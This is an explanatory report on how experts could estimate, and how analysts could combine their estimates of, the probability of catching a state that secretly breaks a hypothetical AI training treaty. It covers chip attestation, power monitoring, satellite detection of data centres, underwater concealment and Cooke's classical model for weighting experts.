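# Structured expert elicitation of detection probabilities for AI treaty verification

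## What a detection probability is and why experts are asked for it

Two states that agree to limit how they train large AI models will each want to know the detection probability, which is the chance of catching the other if it cheats. Most of the checks such a treaty might rely on have never been used against a government trying to defeat them. Analysts therefore have no past results from which to estimate the probability, and they ask experts instead. Structured expert elicitation is a family of methods for doing this with fixed rules for how the analyst words questions, how each expert expresses uncertainty, and how the analyst combines the answers. Risk analysts have used such methods for decades in fields such as reactor safety and volcanology, where people often have to make decisions before they have the data.

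The treaty is hypothetical. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes President Trump as saying that his country would not be "putting on brakes". The channel was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed later that month that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, and that neither side explained how this would work. States can make such a declaration without any way to check it, but a limit on training is harder to accept on trust, since the side that keeps to it falls behind if the other side doesn't.

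### Three ways to check

Proposals for checking such a limit include chip attestation, power monitoring and on-site inspection.

Chip attestation is a signed report from an AI chip about its identity, its software or the work it has done. The chip signs the report with a secret key stored inside it, so a valid signature is evidence that the report came from that chip and nobody altered it on the way. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out a version for training runs. At random moments, the chip's built-in software copies the part of the neural network in the chip's memory and keeps a short fingerprint of it. The owner must later produce a training record that would have led to that fingerprint. This method is vulnerable because the owner has the chip, and hardware security specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access can undermine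 a chip's attestation. Shavit proposes that inspectors examine a random selection of chips for damage, because most such attacks leave physical traces.

Power monitoring means inferring from electricity use whether undeclared or forbidden computing is taking place. A foreign government might obtain grid data by espionage, or the treaty might allow meters. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe how an analyst could use the energy reaching a data centre to estimate roughly how many operations it performed. They warn that such estimates may reveal only large violations. They also list ways to evade monitoring, such as placing the data centre inside a power plant.

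In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a declared or suspected facility. They can count machines, match serial numbers and look for tampering. They need the host's permission, and a host that keeps secrets in the building has legitimate reasons to delay giving it. Shavit suggests that owners could instead ship the servers selected for inspection to a neutral site.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers", each of which could verify compliance by itself if fully built. They include security features on the chip, analog sensors such as power meters, and programmes for whistleblowers. With several layers in place, a state that evades one still has to evade the rest. How much this helps depends on how likely each layer is to detect a violation, and on whether one trick can defeat several at once.

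### Detection probability needs a scenario and a deadline

A detection probability is the chance that a check reveals, within a stated time, a specified violation that a state is trying to hide. The violation scenario describes the cheating in full: its size, its duration, the method of concealment and the state's resources. For a scenario $V$ and a time limit $t$, the detection probability is P(detected within $t$ | $V$), which is undefined unless both $V$ and $t$ are specified.

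The question "How good is attestation?" leaves out both. Shavit's figures show how much this matters for a state with 100,000 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips), each saving a fingerprint about once every ten days. To have a 90% chance of examining at least one incriminating chip within 30 days of the end of a forbidden run, inspectors must examine 771 chips a year if the run takes about $10^{25}$ operations. They must examine about 24,300 a year if the run is the size of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that took about a thirtieth of that computing. With only 771 inspections a year, Shavit's formula gives a detection probability of about 7% for the smaller run. The same chips, software and inspectors can therefore give a detection probability of 90% or 7%, depending on what the state is doing.

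The scenario should include concealment for the same reason. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, defines concealment methods in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) as actions that reduce the probability of detection. Its examples include replacing fuel assemblies with dummies and borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. A check that reliably detects dummy assemblies may not detect borrowed material.

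Nuclear inspectors have long worked with detection probabilities that depend on stated conditions. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts that in 1977 an advisory group gave the IAEA provisional values for four linked goals: an amount of material, a detection time, a detection probability and a false alarm probability. The amount is the "significant quantity", roughly what a state might need for one bomb, now set at 8 kilograms for plutonium. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* presents a model that estimates the detection probability inspectors achieve for diverted amounts from zero to two significant quantities, which gives a curve where each probability applies to a particular amount.

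The deadline for detection can matter as much as the size of the probability. For plutonium that a state has already separated from used reactor fuel, and for highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, the agency's goal was detection within a month. It estimated that a well-prepared state would need seven to ten days to turn such metal into bomb components, which Cochran thought about right. An inspectorate could therefore meet its goal and still report the theft after the components existed. AI verification has a similar problem because, as Shavit points out, once a forbidden training run is over, the state can copy the finished model without anyone noticing. A 90% chance of detection within 30 days of the run's end may be enough to support punishment, but it does little for a treaty partner who needed the run stopped.

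### Missed violations and false alarms

A check can miss a violation, or it can raise an alarm when a state has complied. Detection probability concerns only the first error. The IAEA writes β for the probability of missing a real diversion, so the detection probability is 1 − β. It writes α for the probability of a false alarm, which it generally sets very low, for example at 1%.

Lowering the threshold for an alarm raises both the detection probability and the false alarm rate. Suppose a data centre's declared work should draw 50 megawatts and the meter reads 53. An inspectorate that raises an alarm at any excess over 2 megawatts will catch more hidden computing than one that waits for 5, but it will also wrongly accuse more states whose cooling systems used more power than usual. Because an inspectorate could reach a detection probability of 100% by always raising an alarm, experts who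 estimate a detection probability need to know the threshold, or at least the false alarm rate that the parties will accept.

That rate has to be very low when the checks are automatic. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a system for two rival states, envisages screening millions of workloads a day. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a million honest workloads a day would produce ten thousand false alarms daily. Some mismatches will come from software faults or from a cosmic ray flipping a bit, and a cheating state can claim that its mismatch was one of these. The draft calls for an agreed procedure for deciding whether a mismatch was due to error or malice. The wording of an elicitation question therefore matters, because "detected" might mean that a monitor flagged something or that the inspectorate concluded there was a violation. An expert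 may reasonably put the probability of the first at 90% and the second at 40%.

To estimate from an alarm how likely it is that the other side is cheating, a government needs the detection probability, the false alarm rate and a prior estimate of how often states cheat. If violations are rare enough, most alarms will be false even when the check has a detection probability of 95%.

### What arithmetic can settle

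Part of a detection probability can be calculated without expert judgement. Suppose 1% of the workloads in a data centre are illicit and inspectors draw 300 at random from a complete list. Each draw has a 0.99 chance of being legitimate, so the chance of drawing at least one illicit workload is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. The IAEA plans its inspections with a similar formula, $n = N(1 - \beta^{1/D})$, where $N$ is the number of items, $D$ the number of falsified ones, $\beta$ the accepted probability of missing them all, and $n$ the number to check. For 30,000 workloads, 300 of them illicit, and a $\beta$ of 5%, the formula gives 299.

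Detection requires both selection (drawing a falsified item) and identification (recognising that it is falsified). The IAEA states that its formula gives the detection probability only if identification is certain.

If inspectors recognise each illicit workload they draw only half the time, independently of the others, each draw has a 0.5% chance of exposing the state, and the detection probability falls to $1 - 0.995^{300}$, or about 78%. If instead there is a 50% chance that the state has found a way to defeat the test altogether, and recognition is otherwise perfect, the detection probability is half of 95%, or about 48%. An expert who says that the test works about half the time might mean either of these.

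More sampling repairs one of these and hardly touches the other:

| Workloads sampled | Recognition certain | Each illicit draw recognised half the time | 50% chance that the test is defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 32% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 48% |
| 600 | over 99% | 95% | 50% |
| 1,200 | over 99% | over 99% | 50% |

In the last column the state's secret method sets a ceiling which no number of inspectors can raise. A determined government probably belongs nearer to that column than to the one beside it. The working draft observes that an attacker can build a replica of the verification system, practise on it in private and bring to the real one only those methods that have proved reliable. Tricks that survive such rehearsal will tend to work every time. (The draft expects layered defences to help here, since the attacker must get past all of them at once on every attempt.)

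Shavit's 90% figures are selection probabilities too. They hold if one fingerprint from a forbidden run is enough to prove the violation, if physical inspection exposes tampering, and if the list of chips is complete. Shavit states these conditions and treats several as unsolved problems. Chips sold before the scheme began may lie outside it, and some chips would probably need an exemption for other scientific work. Random sampling from a list cannot find a workload on an unlisted machine.

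The gap between 78% and 48% can decide whether a treaty deters. The draft borrows a rule from cryptography, where Aumann and Lindell studied opponents who cheat only if they can stay hidden. Under this rule, cheating is not worthwhile once the detection probability times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If getting caught would lose a state twice what it hopes to gain, the threshold is 50%, so a 78% chance of detection deters it and a 48% chance does not. But the 48% reflects the verifier's uncertainty about whether a working trick exists, while the state has tested the trick on its replica and has a good idea of the answer. The state faces a detection probability near zero if it has the trick and near 95% if it doesn't, so the verifier's estimate can be reasonable and still not match the probability that any actual cheater faces.

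### Why the rest falls to experts

The best source for the two 50% figures would be a record of attempts, but for AI verification there is hardly any. Baker and colleagues state that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and they expect that states could get round the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research has advanced a good deal. Wasil and colleagues say it is still undetermined how well some hardware methods work in the real world, and they ask for red-team exercises, in which a friendly team plays the cheater. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, though a few years of serious effort might change that. Negotiators need some figure before then to decide what to build and how many inspectors to hire. They can leave the judgment implicit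 in the design or openly ask experts for it. A few authors have already put numbers on AI verification, with methods that differ a good deal in rigour.

The target question is the one whose answer the analyst wants but does not have. Experts usually answer it with quantiles, which are values that they think the truth will fall below with a stated probability. Suppose a specialist in chip security is asked how many of a hundred violations inspectors would catch, and gives 20, 55 and 85 as her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the number is below 20, a 50% chance that it is below 55, and a 5% chance that it is above 85. The width of this range shows how uncertain she is, which an answer of "about 55" would not.

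Whether to believe her range depends on her calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often her claims turn out true. The range between her 5% and 95% quantiles should contain the truth nine times in ten. If she answers 40 questions and the truth falls inside about 36 of her ranges, she is well calibrated. If it falls inside only 20, her ranges are too narrow. This is overconfidence, the most familiar fault in expert judgment. An expert can also be well calibrated but still useless if her ranges are so wide that they exclude almost nothing.

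To check experts' calibration, the analyst needs seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers the analyst knows or soon will. For power monitoring, the analyst might ask for the peak load of a particular data centre last August, having meter readings that the experts have not seen. For inspection, the question might be in how many of 50 doctored circuit boards a laboratory team found the tampering. The experts' results on seed questions are evidence about their answers to the target question only to the extent that both require the same skill, and reading a load curve may not be much like guessing what secret methods a foreign intelligence service has.

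Aggregation combines the experts' answers into one distribution. The simplest formula weights all experts equally. Another uses performance weights, which are based on the experts' scores on seed questions. Cooke's classical model is the best-known way of computing these weights. A group can also reach a joint distribution by discussion. With any of these methods, a combined figure can hide disagreement. If one expert is nearly sure that inspectors would catch 10 violations in 100 and another is nearly sure of 90, the average is 50, which both think is wrong. The combined distribution has two peaks, but a reader who sees only its mean can't tell that the experts disagree about whether the test has already been beaten.

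### Asking for something countable

Analysts often ask experts for a count instead of a probability, such as how many of 100 such attempts the inspectors would catch. A count has a definite true value, even if only an imagined one, so an expert can sensibly give quantiles for it. It is less clear what a 5% quantile for the probability of a single event would mean. Picturing a hundred attempts also makes experts decide what an attempt looks like, which tends to reveal disagreements about the scenario before they become disagreements about the number. In principle, a red team could also carry out part of the count by making, say, twenty attempts on a test facility, and analysts could compare the result with the forecasts.

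But this wording also carries assumptions, the first of which is about what varies across the hundred attempts. In the earlier example, the test works 95% of the time unless the state has a way to defeat it, and there is a 50% chance that it does. If the attempts come from a hundred separate states, each with an independent 50% chance of having found a method, inspectors would catch about 48, and an expert could give a 90% range of roughly 39 to 56. If one state makes all hundred attempts with the same method, inspectors would catch either about 95 or none, and the 90% range would be 0 to 98. The average is the same in both cases. If the question doesn't specify which case is meant, two experts with identical beliefs could therefore give ranges 17 and 98 points wide, and an analyst would wrongly attribute the difference to temperament.

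The idea of repeated attempts also assumes that neither side learns from them. In a real series, the inspectors would study the first attempts they caught, and the state would drop methods that had failed. The question put to experts has to rule out this learning. It could describe the scenario in full and then ask, "Imagine 100 states with these resources, each making one attempt of this kind and knowing nothing of the others. In how many cases would the inspectorate conclude, within 90 days, that there had been a violation?"

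Even that version treats the attempts as given, but governments choose whether to attempt a violation. States that have looked for a way past the inspectors and found none will mostly comply. The violations that do occur will come disproportionately from states with a method they trust, so inspectors would catch a smaller share of them than of the hundred attempts in the question.

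## The detection estimates now offered for AI agreements

Nobody appears to have published a structured expert elicitation of how likely AI verification layers are to catch a cheating state. No known study has applied Cooke's classical model, SHELF (experts settle on a distribution through discussion), Delphi (they revise anonymous answers over several rounds) or Delphi's descendant IDEA to this question. Researchers have used structured methods on other questions about AI, such as whether the US government will lead a project to build it. For estimates of detection, negotiators have to rely on grades, rankings, physical calculations and a few numbers that small groups of authors produced themselves.

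### Grades and rankings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give "rough feasibility estimates" for a long list of mechanisms, along with the research time each would need. The estimates are their own judgments, informed by the literature and conversations with experts, and assume the violator is a state with ample resources. They think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if a state let them in, whereas a chip that reports its own location first needs better protection for its secret key. They expect that it would take engineers less than two years to design and test a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip and checks its work. They doubt that power readings alone would reveal what a chip is doing if its owner wants to disguise it.

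Feasibility is different from detection probability. A processor that takes two years to develop might catch far more violations than cameras that inspectors could install next month. In their one comparison that bears directly on detection, Scher and Thiergart expect that following chips from the factory will work better than searching for secret data centres. They reason that few companies make the chips, and that advances in distributed training will let many small sites act as one large one.

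*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) sorts 28 mechanisms for checking a ban on certain kinds of AI research into four groups by target, such as covert projects or declared organisations. It ranks the mechanisms within each group by priority, informally weighing benefits, including effectiveness, against drawbacks, including lost privacy and the research still needed. Among the eight mechanisms for covert projects, whistleblowers rank first, polygraphs seventh and sting operations last. The sixth mechanism, just above polygraphs, is for world leaders to declare publicly that taking part in a covert project is a serious offence. Scher notes that such declarations aren't verification in the usual sense, so a higher rank can't be read as a higher detection probability.

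The ranking also covers three kinds of violator at once: secret state projects, established AI companies and rogue academics. A reward for whistleblowers might well expose a company with thousands of employees but fail to expose a project run by fifty vetted people on a military base. Scher's only numerical estimate of a ban's effect, which he calls speculative, is that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. This estimate is about how many people would still try, not how many of them inspectors would catch.

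Scher is more definite about very small violations. He cites an analysis by Barnett, who found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known language models took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.) Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable.

### Finding a data centre that nobody is hiding

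Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that a facility of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts (MW), is "mostly detectable" if its owner doesn't try to hide it. They expect detection to get much harder below that size.

Their argument is mainly about cooling. A 10 MW data centre uses cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd from above. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the facility can use air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel. At 100, it fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research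 organisation maps large data centres, adds backup generators and substations to the features that reveal a site.

Electricity records are less distinctive. A steady 10 MW load stands out to a utility, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW. A 100 kW load does not stand out among those of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

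The claim that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 MW comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. They don't state how many facilities above 10 MW the sample contained, and the meaning of "100%" depends on that number. If the classifier's true detection rate is $p$, it will find all of $n$ facilities with probability $p^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p = 0.05^{1/n}$, the lowest rate that a perfect score leaves reasonably plausible:

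| Facilities tested, all found | Lowest plausible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 100 | 97% |

The misses are weak evidence for the same reason. Four misses in four tries are compatible with a detection rate as high as 53%, since $(1 - 0.53)^4$ is about 5%. The classifier missed every site below 10 MW, but the largest of these was 3.2 MW, so the sample has no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. The point where detection fails could be anywhere from 3.2 MW to the size of the smallest facility the classifier found. The economics of cooling towers is a separate reason to put that point near 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on this single open analysis. They argue that it is enough to show that detection at 10 MW is possible, but not to establish the smallest size that a determined search or an intelligence agency could find.

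They also give no false alarm rate. Some false leads are probably tolerable, since Koopmanschap and Barten propose using satellites as a first filter, followed by other methods. But the whole process then has a lower detection probability than the classifier alone, because an analyst can dismiss a correct lead.

A more serious problem is that a classifier can only be tested on data centres whose locations are already known. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres are so obscure that its searchers will find no news, rumours or database entries about them. Test samples will tend to omit these sites, so the results probably overstate the method's accuracy. Epoch AI also warns that a site's true cooling capacity may be between half and twice what its model infers from the fans, so a site estimated at 10 MW could be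 anywhere from 5 to 20 MW.

### What concealment does to the estimate

A treaty partner mostly needs to know about facilities that a state is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. This cautious statement is compatible with almost any detection probability, because an inspectorate could not rule out such a site whether its chance of finding one was 20% or 95%. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that the effects of active concealment remain very uncertain.

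They do attempt a rough upper bound from production figures. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips made so far, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the other 4.5 million as well, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, and they take this as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, however. Epoch AI has located the facilities that house only about 15% of the chips. (That isn't a detection rate either, since Epoch AI was looking only for large sites and only in public sources.)

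Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, work through one method of concealment in much more detail. Their scenario is a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed pods about 35 metres down, drawing 150 to 200 MW. All of that power ends up as heat in the sea. The warming at the surface is roughly

$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{c\,v\,w\,h}$$

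where $P$ is the heat released per second, $c$ the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, $v$ the speed of the current, $w$ the width of the cluster and $h$ the depth of water through which the heat mixes. For 200 MW, a cluster 100 metres wide and a mixed layer of 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres per second keeps the warming down to 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. Currents off most open coasts are faster than that. In nearly still water, the same kind of calculation gives a warming of 0.7 to 2.4°C, which satellites might notice, so a state would avoid lakes and sheltered inlets.

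Sound is slightly more promising. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating sensor would pick up the cluster from 5 to 20 kilometres away. The sensor would probably have to be inside the state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. The estimate is also very uncertain, because they allow an error of 15 decibels in the loudness of the source, which changes the range tenfold under their rule for how sound fades with distance. Even a clear signal might not count as detection for a treaty's purposes, because ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies.

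They conclude that a working cluster might stay completely hidden, but that monitors would be "much more likely" to catch it during construction or maintenance. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables such a site needs. Monitoring these ships would not catch a state that laid its cable before the treaty began, but that state would still need to make repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Some repairs require a person to unplug a part and put it back, so ships would probably have to keep returning to the site.

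The temperatures and distances in this study come from physics, but "unlikely" and "much more likely" are the authors' judgments. A reader might take "unlikely" to mean 5% or 30%. To turn it into a detection probability, someone would have to estimate how closely monitors will watch the cable fleet, how often repair ships will visit, and how likely an analyst who sees one is to realise what it is doing. Specialists in naval intelligence could give quantiles for each of these. Teague and colleagues think a state could more easily hide a data centre in a mine or an ordinary industrial building, but no comparable calculation seems to exist for either.

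### How many chips a state could divert

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has come closer to an elicited quantity. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, with a supplement on covert projects. The team estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This 80% interval assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the interval would run from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

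The team estimates how much the state could take unnoticed, and a detection probability can be derived from that amount with two assumptions. The first is that there is a largest share the state could divert without producing unambiguous evidence. The second is that the interval expresses the team's uncertainty about that share, with a 10% chance that it lies below the interval and a 10% chance that it lies above. A diversion of 0.1% would then produce unambiguous evidence with a probability of about 10%, and a diversion of 1.4% with a probability of about 90%. The team hasn't presented its estimate this way. These probabilities also depend heavily on the word "unambiguous", since a government might have strong suspicions well before it had proof.

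The width of the interval affects how intrusive the rest of the treaty needs to be. If 0.1% of computing is hidden, inspectors have reason to slow forbidden training on the declared chips by up to a factor of a thousand, because until then the declared chips remain the greater danger. If 1.4% is hidden, they have reason to slow it only by a factor of up to about 70, and a much less intrusive regime would be enough.

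Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the team's estimate as a single figure, stating that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. If this refers to the same quantity, the missing 1.5% is slightly above the top of the 80% interval, so readers who take it as the central estimate will be more pessimistic than the team. The team has said that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain, but the published interval doesn't show how far apart those intuitions were.

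Acquiring chips unnoticed is also a different event from running them unnoticed. Chips in a warehouse give off no heat and need few staff. Once they are running, 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 500 MW at Koopmanschap and Barten's rate, and the project would need researchers who might talk. The probability that the whole violation stays hidden is

$$P(\text{acquired unnoticed}) \times P(\text{run unnoticed} \mid \text{acquired unnoticed}).$$

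If a state had a 50% chance of acquiring chips undetected and, having done so, a 20% chance of keeping the project hidden, it would escape detection 10% of the time. The acquisition figure alone would put the chance of detection at 50%, but the overall chance would be 90%. The second probability has to be conditional because a state that has already diverted chips undetected is probably better than average at concealment. The team estimates this stage in words rather than numbers, and thinks a project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents is "very likely" to be detected, though it is less sure of this.

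### What is missing from these estimates

The estimates are hard to compare because they assume different scenarios. Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of about a million missing chips is roughly 5% of the 20.2 million made, more than three times the top of the AI Futures Project's interval. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Koopmanschap and Barten's describes what open sources leave unexplained today, while the AI Futures Project's describes what a state could take from a future stock while the United States was actively looking. The estimates also convert chips to power differently. Koopmanschap and Barten allow 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, while Teague and colleagues' figures imply 15 to 20 MW for the same number. At those rates, a facility reaches the 10 MW threshold with 5,000 to 7,000 H100-equivalents.

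The estimates also come from a small group. Scher wrote or co-wrote two of the works discussed here, commented on the underwater study, and co-wrote the draft treaty on which Koopmanschap and Barten based their division of the problem. Teague and colleagues also thank Baker and Harack, who led two earlier reviews of verification methods. This is normal in a young field, and outside comments probably improved the work. But agreement within this group is weaker evidence than agreement among people who answered separately before seeing each other's views. It would also help to hear from people who have worked professionally on hiding facilities or finding them.

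None of these estimates appears to come with the experts' scores on questions with known answers, although parts of the subject would allow such scoring. An analyst could assemble twenty data centres of between 3 and 10 MW, the range missing from Clymer's sample, ask each expert for a range for how many a classifier will find, and then run the classifier. The result would help fill the gap in the evidence and show which experts' ranges were too narrow.

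Some estimates come with much fuller reasoning than others. Teague and colleagues print their calculations, so a reader who doubts that a pod's hull absorbs 15 to 25 decibels can substitute another value and work out a new range. Koopmanschap and Barten give no calculation for reducing 4.5 million untraced chips to about one million, so a reader who would have guessed three million can't tell whose estimate overlooks something.

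## Cooke's classical model and the case for weighting experts by their scores

When two experts give incompatible estimates of how many chips are missing, an analyst can compare their arguments or test the experts themselves. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, built the classical model around such a test and described it in his 1991 book, *Experts in Uncertainty*. The model weights experts by their scores on seed questions.

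### Experts as hypotheses

"Classical" in Cooke's model refers to classical hypothesis testing. An expert who gives quantiles for a series of quantities is claiming that the true values will fall below each quantile a stated fraction of the time. Cooke treats that claim as a hypothesis, which the analyst tests against data before relying on the expert, much as an engineer would check a power meter against a known load before installing it.

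Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, ask whether an expert whose seed answers were overconfident and inaccurate should have as much influence as one whose answers were precise and accurate. An analyst who weights all experts equally is in effect answering yes, often without having checked how they did on the seed questions.

Cooke and Goossens also answer the complaint that there is nothing to test the experts on. In their view, a problem calls for expert judgment only if nobody can measure the answer in practice but a relevant science exists. For example, nobody will measure how much of a poison kills a person, but toxicologists have results for other species. A relevant science has relevant measurements, which the analyst can turn into seed questions. If the analyst can't find any seed questions, Cooke and Goossens accept that the study has to settle for something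 less, such as a survey of opinion. For AI verification, trials with doctored circuit boards could supply seed questions, though experts who score well on them may not judge an unseen method of concealment well.

The model is also meant to produce a result that people who disagree can accept. Cooke and Goossens set four conditions: outsiders can check the data and reproduce the result, the experts' answers are tested empirically, the scoring rewards experts for saying what they believe, and nobody prejudges the experts. The parties commit to the procedure before they see the result, so anyone who then rejects it on rational grounds has to point to a condition the procedure violated. Rival governments might find this easier to accept than each other's choice of experts, although Cooke and Goossens admit that a party can always walk out because the result hurts its interests.

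### The calibration score

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers to a question into four intervals. If she is well calibrated, the true value falls into them with probabilities

$$p = (0.05,\ 0.45,\ 0.45,\ 0.05).$$

The analyst counts how many of the $N$ true values fell into each interval and divides by $N$ to get the observed shares $s = (s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4)$. The gap between the observed and expected shares is

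$$I(s,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i},$$

where an empty interval contributes zero. This is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. If the expert is well calibrated and her errors on different questions are independent, then $2N\,I(s,p)$ approximately follows a standard curve, the chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Her calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable is at least as large as the value she got:

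$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\,I(s,p)\right).$$

A score near zero means that a well-calibrated expert would hardly ever do this badly by chance.

Suppose there are ten seed questions. The true values fall 1, 4, 4, 1 across expert A's intervals, so $I(s,p) = 0.2\ln 2 + 0.8\ln(0.4/0.45)$, which is about 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives a statistic of about 0.89 and a calibration score of 0.83. This is the highest possible score with ten seeds, because a perfect match would require half a true value in each outer interval. The true values fall 3, 2, 2, 3 across expert B's intervals, so six of the ten lie outside B's 90% ranges, when about one should. B's statistic is 15.0 and the score is about 0.002.

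Other patterns show what the score does and doesn't punish:

| True values in the four intervals | Likely fault | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 (Expert A) | None | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | Ranges slightly too wide | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | Medians slightly too high | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | Ranges too narrow | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1, 8, 1 | Medians much too low | 7.58 | 0.055 |
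| 3, 2, 2, 3 (Expert B) | Ranges far too narrow | 15.0 | 0.002 |

With only ten seeds, the test is lenient. The expert in the fourth row gave ranges that missed the true value on four of the ten seeds, when they should have missed it on one, and she still clears the usual 5% threshold. With the same pattern over twenty seeds, the statistic would double and her score would fall to about 0.006. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, argue for at least 15 when the workshop has at least a day and no more than 35 target questions.

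Hanea and Nane also warn against reading much into the difference between two respectable scores. The third row of the table shows their example of an expert who gave the same answers as Expert A except for four medians, which happened to equal the true values. The counting rule puts a true value that equals the median into the interval below it, so these four perfect guesses cut the score from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane consider both experts well calibrated, and they show that with ten seeds the chi-square curve is a poor approximation to the statistic's actual distribution. But the model multiplies this score into the weight, so if the two experts' ranges were equally informative, the one with the perfect guesses would get less than half the weight of the other.

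### From scores to weights

To penalise very wide ranges, the model also scores how concentrated an expert's distributions are. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, if it is known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. (For a percentage, 0 to 100 will do.) The analyst then compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over that interval. If $r_i$ is the fraction of the interval that lies in the expert's $i$-th section, her information score for the question is

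$$K = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i},$$

and the analyst averages this over the seeds. When answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, the comparison is with a distribution that is flat on a logarithmic scale.

For the chip security specialist who gave quantiles of 20, 55 and 85 violations in a hundred, the four sections cover 20%, 35%, 30% and 15% of the scale, and the information score is 0.17. If she had said 50, 55 and 60, the score would be 1.76. The true answer has almost no influence on this score, so an expert can raise it by being overconfident. The score also depends on the other experts, whose answers help set the interval, so analysts can't compare information scores from different studies.

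The weight of expert $e$ is the product of the two scores, provided that her calibration score reaches a cutoff $\alpha$:

$$w_e = \begin{cases} C_e K_e & \text{if } C_e \ge \alpha \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Calibration dominates this product because calibration scores commonly differ by factors of thousands, while information scores rarely differ by more than about a factor of ten. If Expert A has an information score of 0.5 and Expert B has 1.76, A's weight is about 0.41 and B's is about 0.003. To match A's weight, B would need an information score above 200. Halving the width of a range adds about 0.6, and when Hanea and Nane simulated whole-number percentage answers, no information score exceeded 3.5. With a calibration cutoff of 0.05, B gets no weight, however narrow the ranges.

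The cutoff is there to encourage honest answers. Cooke proved that, over a long series of questions, an expert who wants as much weight as possible does best by stating the quantiles she really believes. His proof requires a cutoff but doesn't specify its value. In practice, the analyst usually tries all the possibilities, starting with the best-calibrated expert alone, then the best two, and so on. The analyst scores each combination on the seeds as if it were one more expert and keeps the one with the highest product of calibration and information. The resulting cutoff can be well above 0.05, which is only a convention from hypothesis testing.

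This rule can exclude an expert who would have helped. Cooke and Goossens describe a study of Dutch office rents in which three portfolio managers had calibration scores of 0.33, 0.15 and 0.02. A combination of the first and third would have scored better than the first alone. But under the rule an analyst can't include the third without the better-calibrated second, so the first manager got all the weight.

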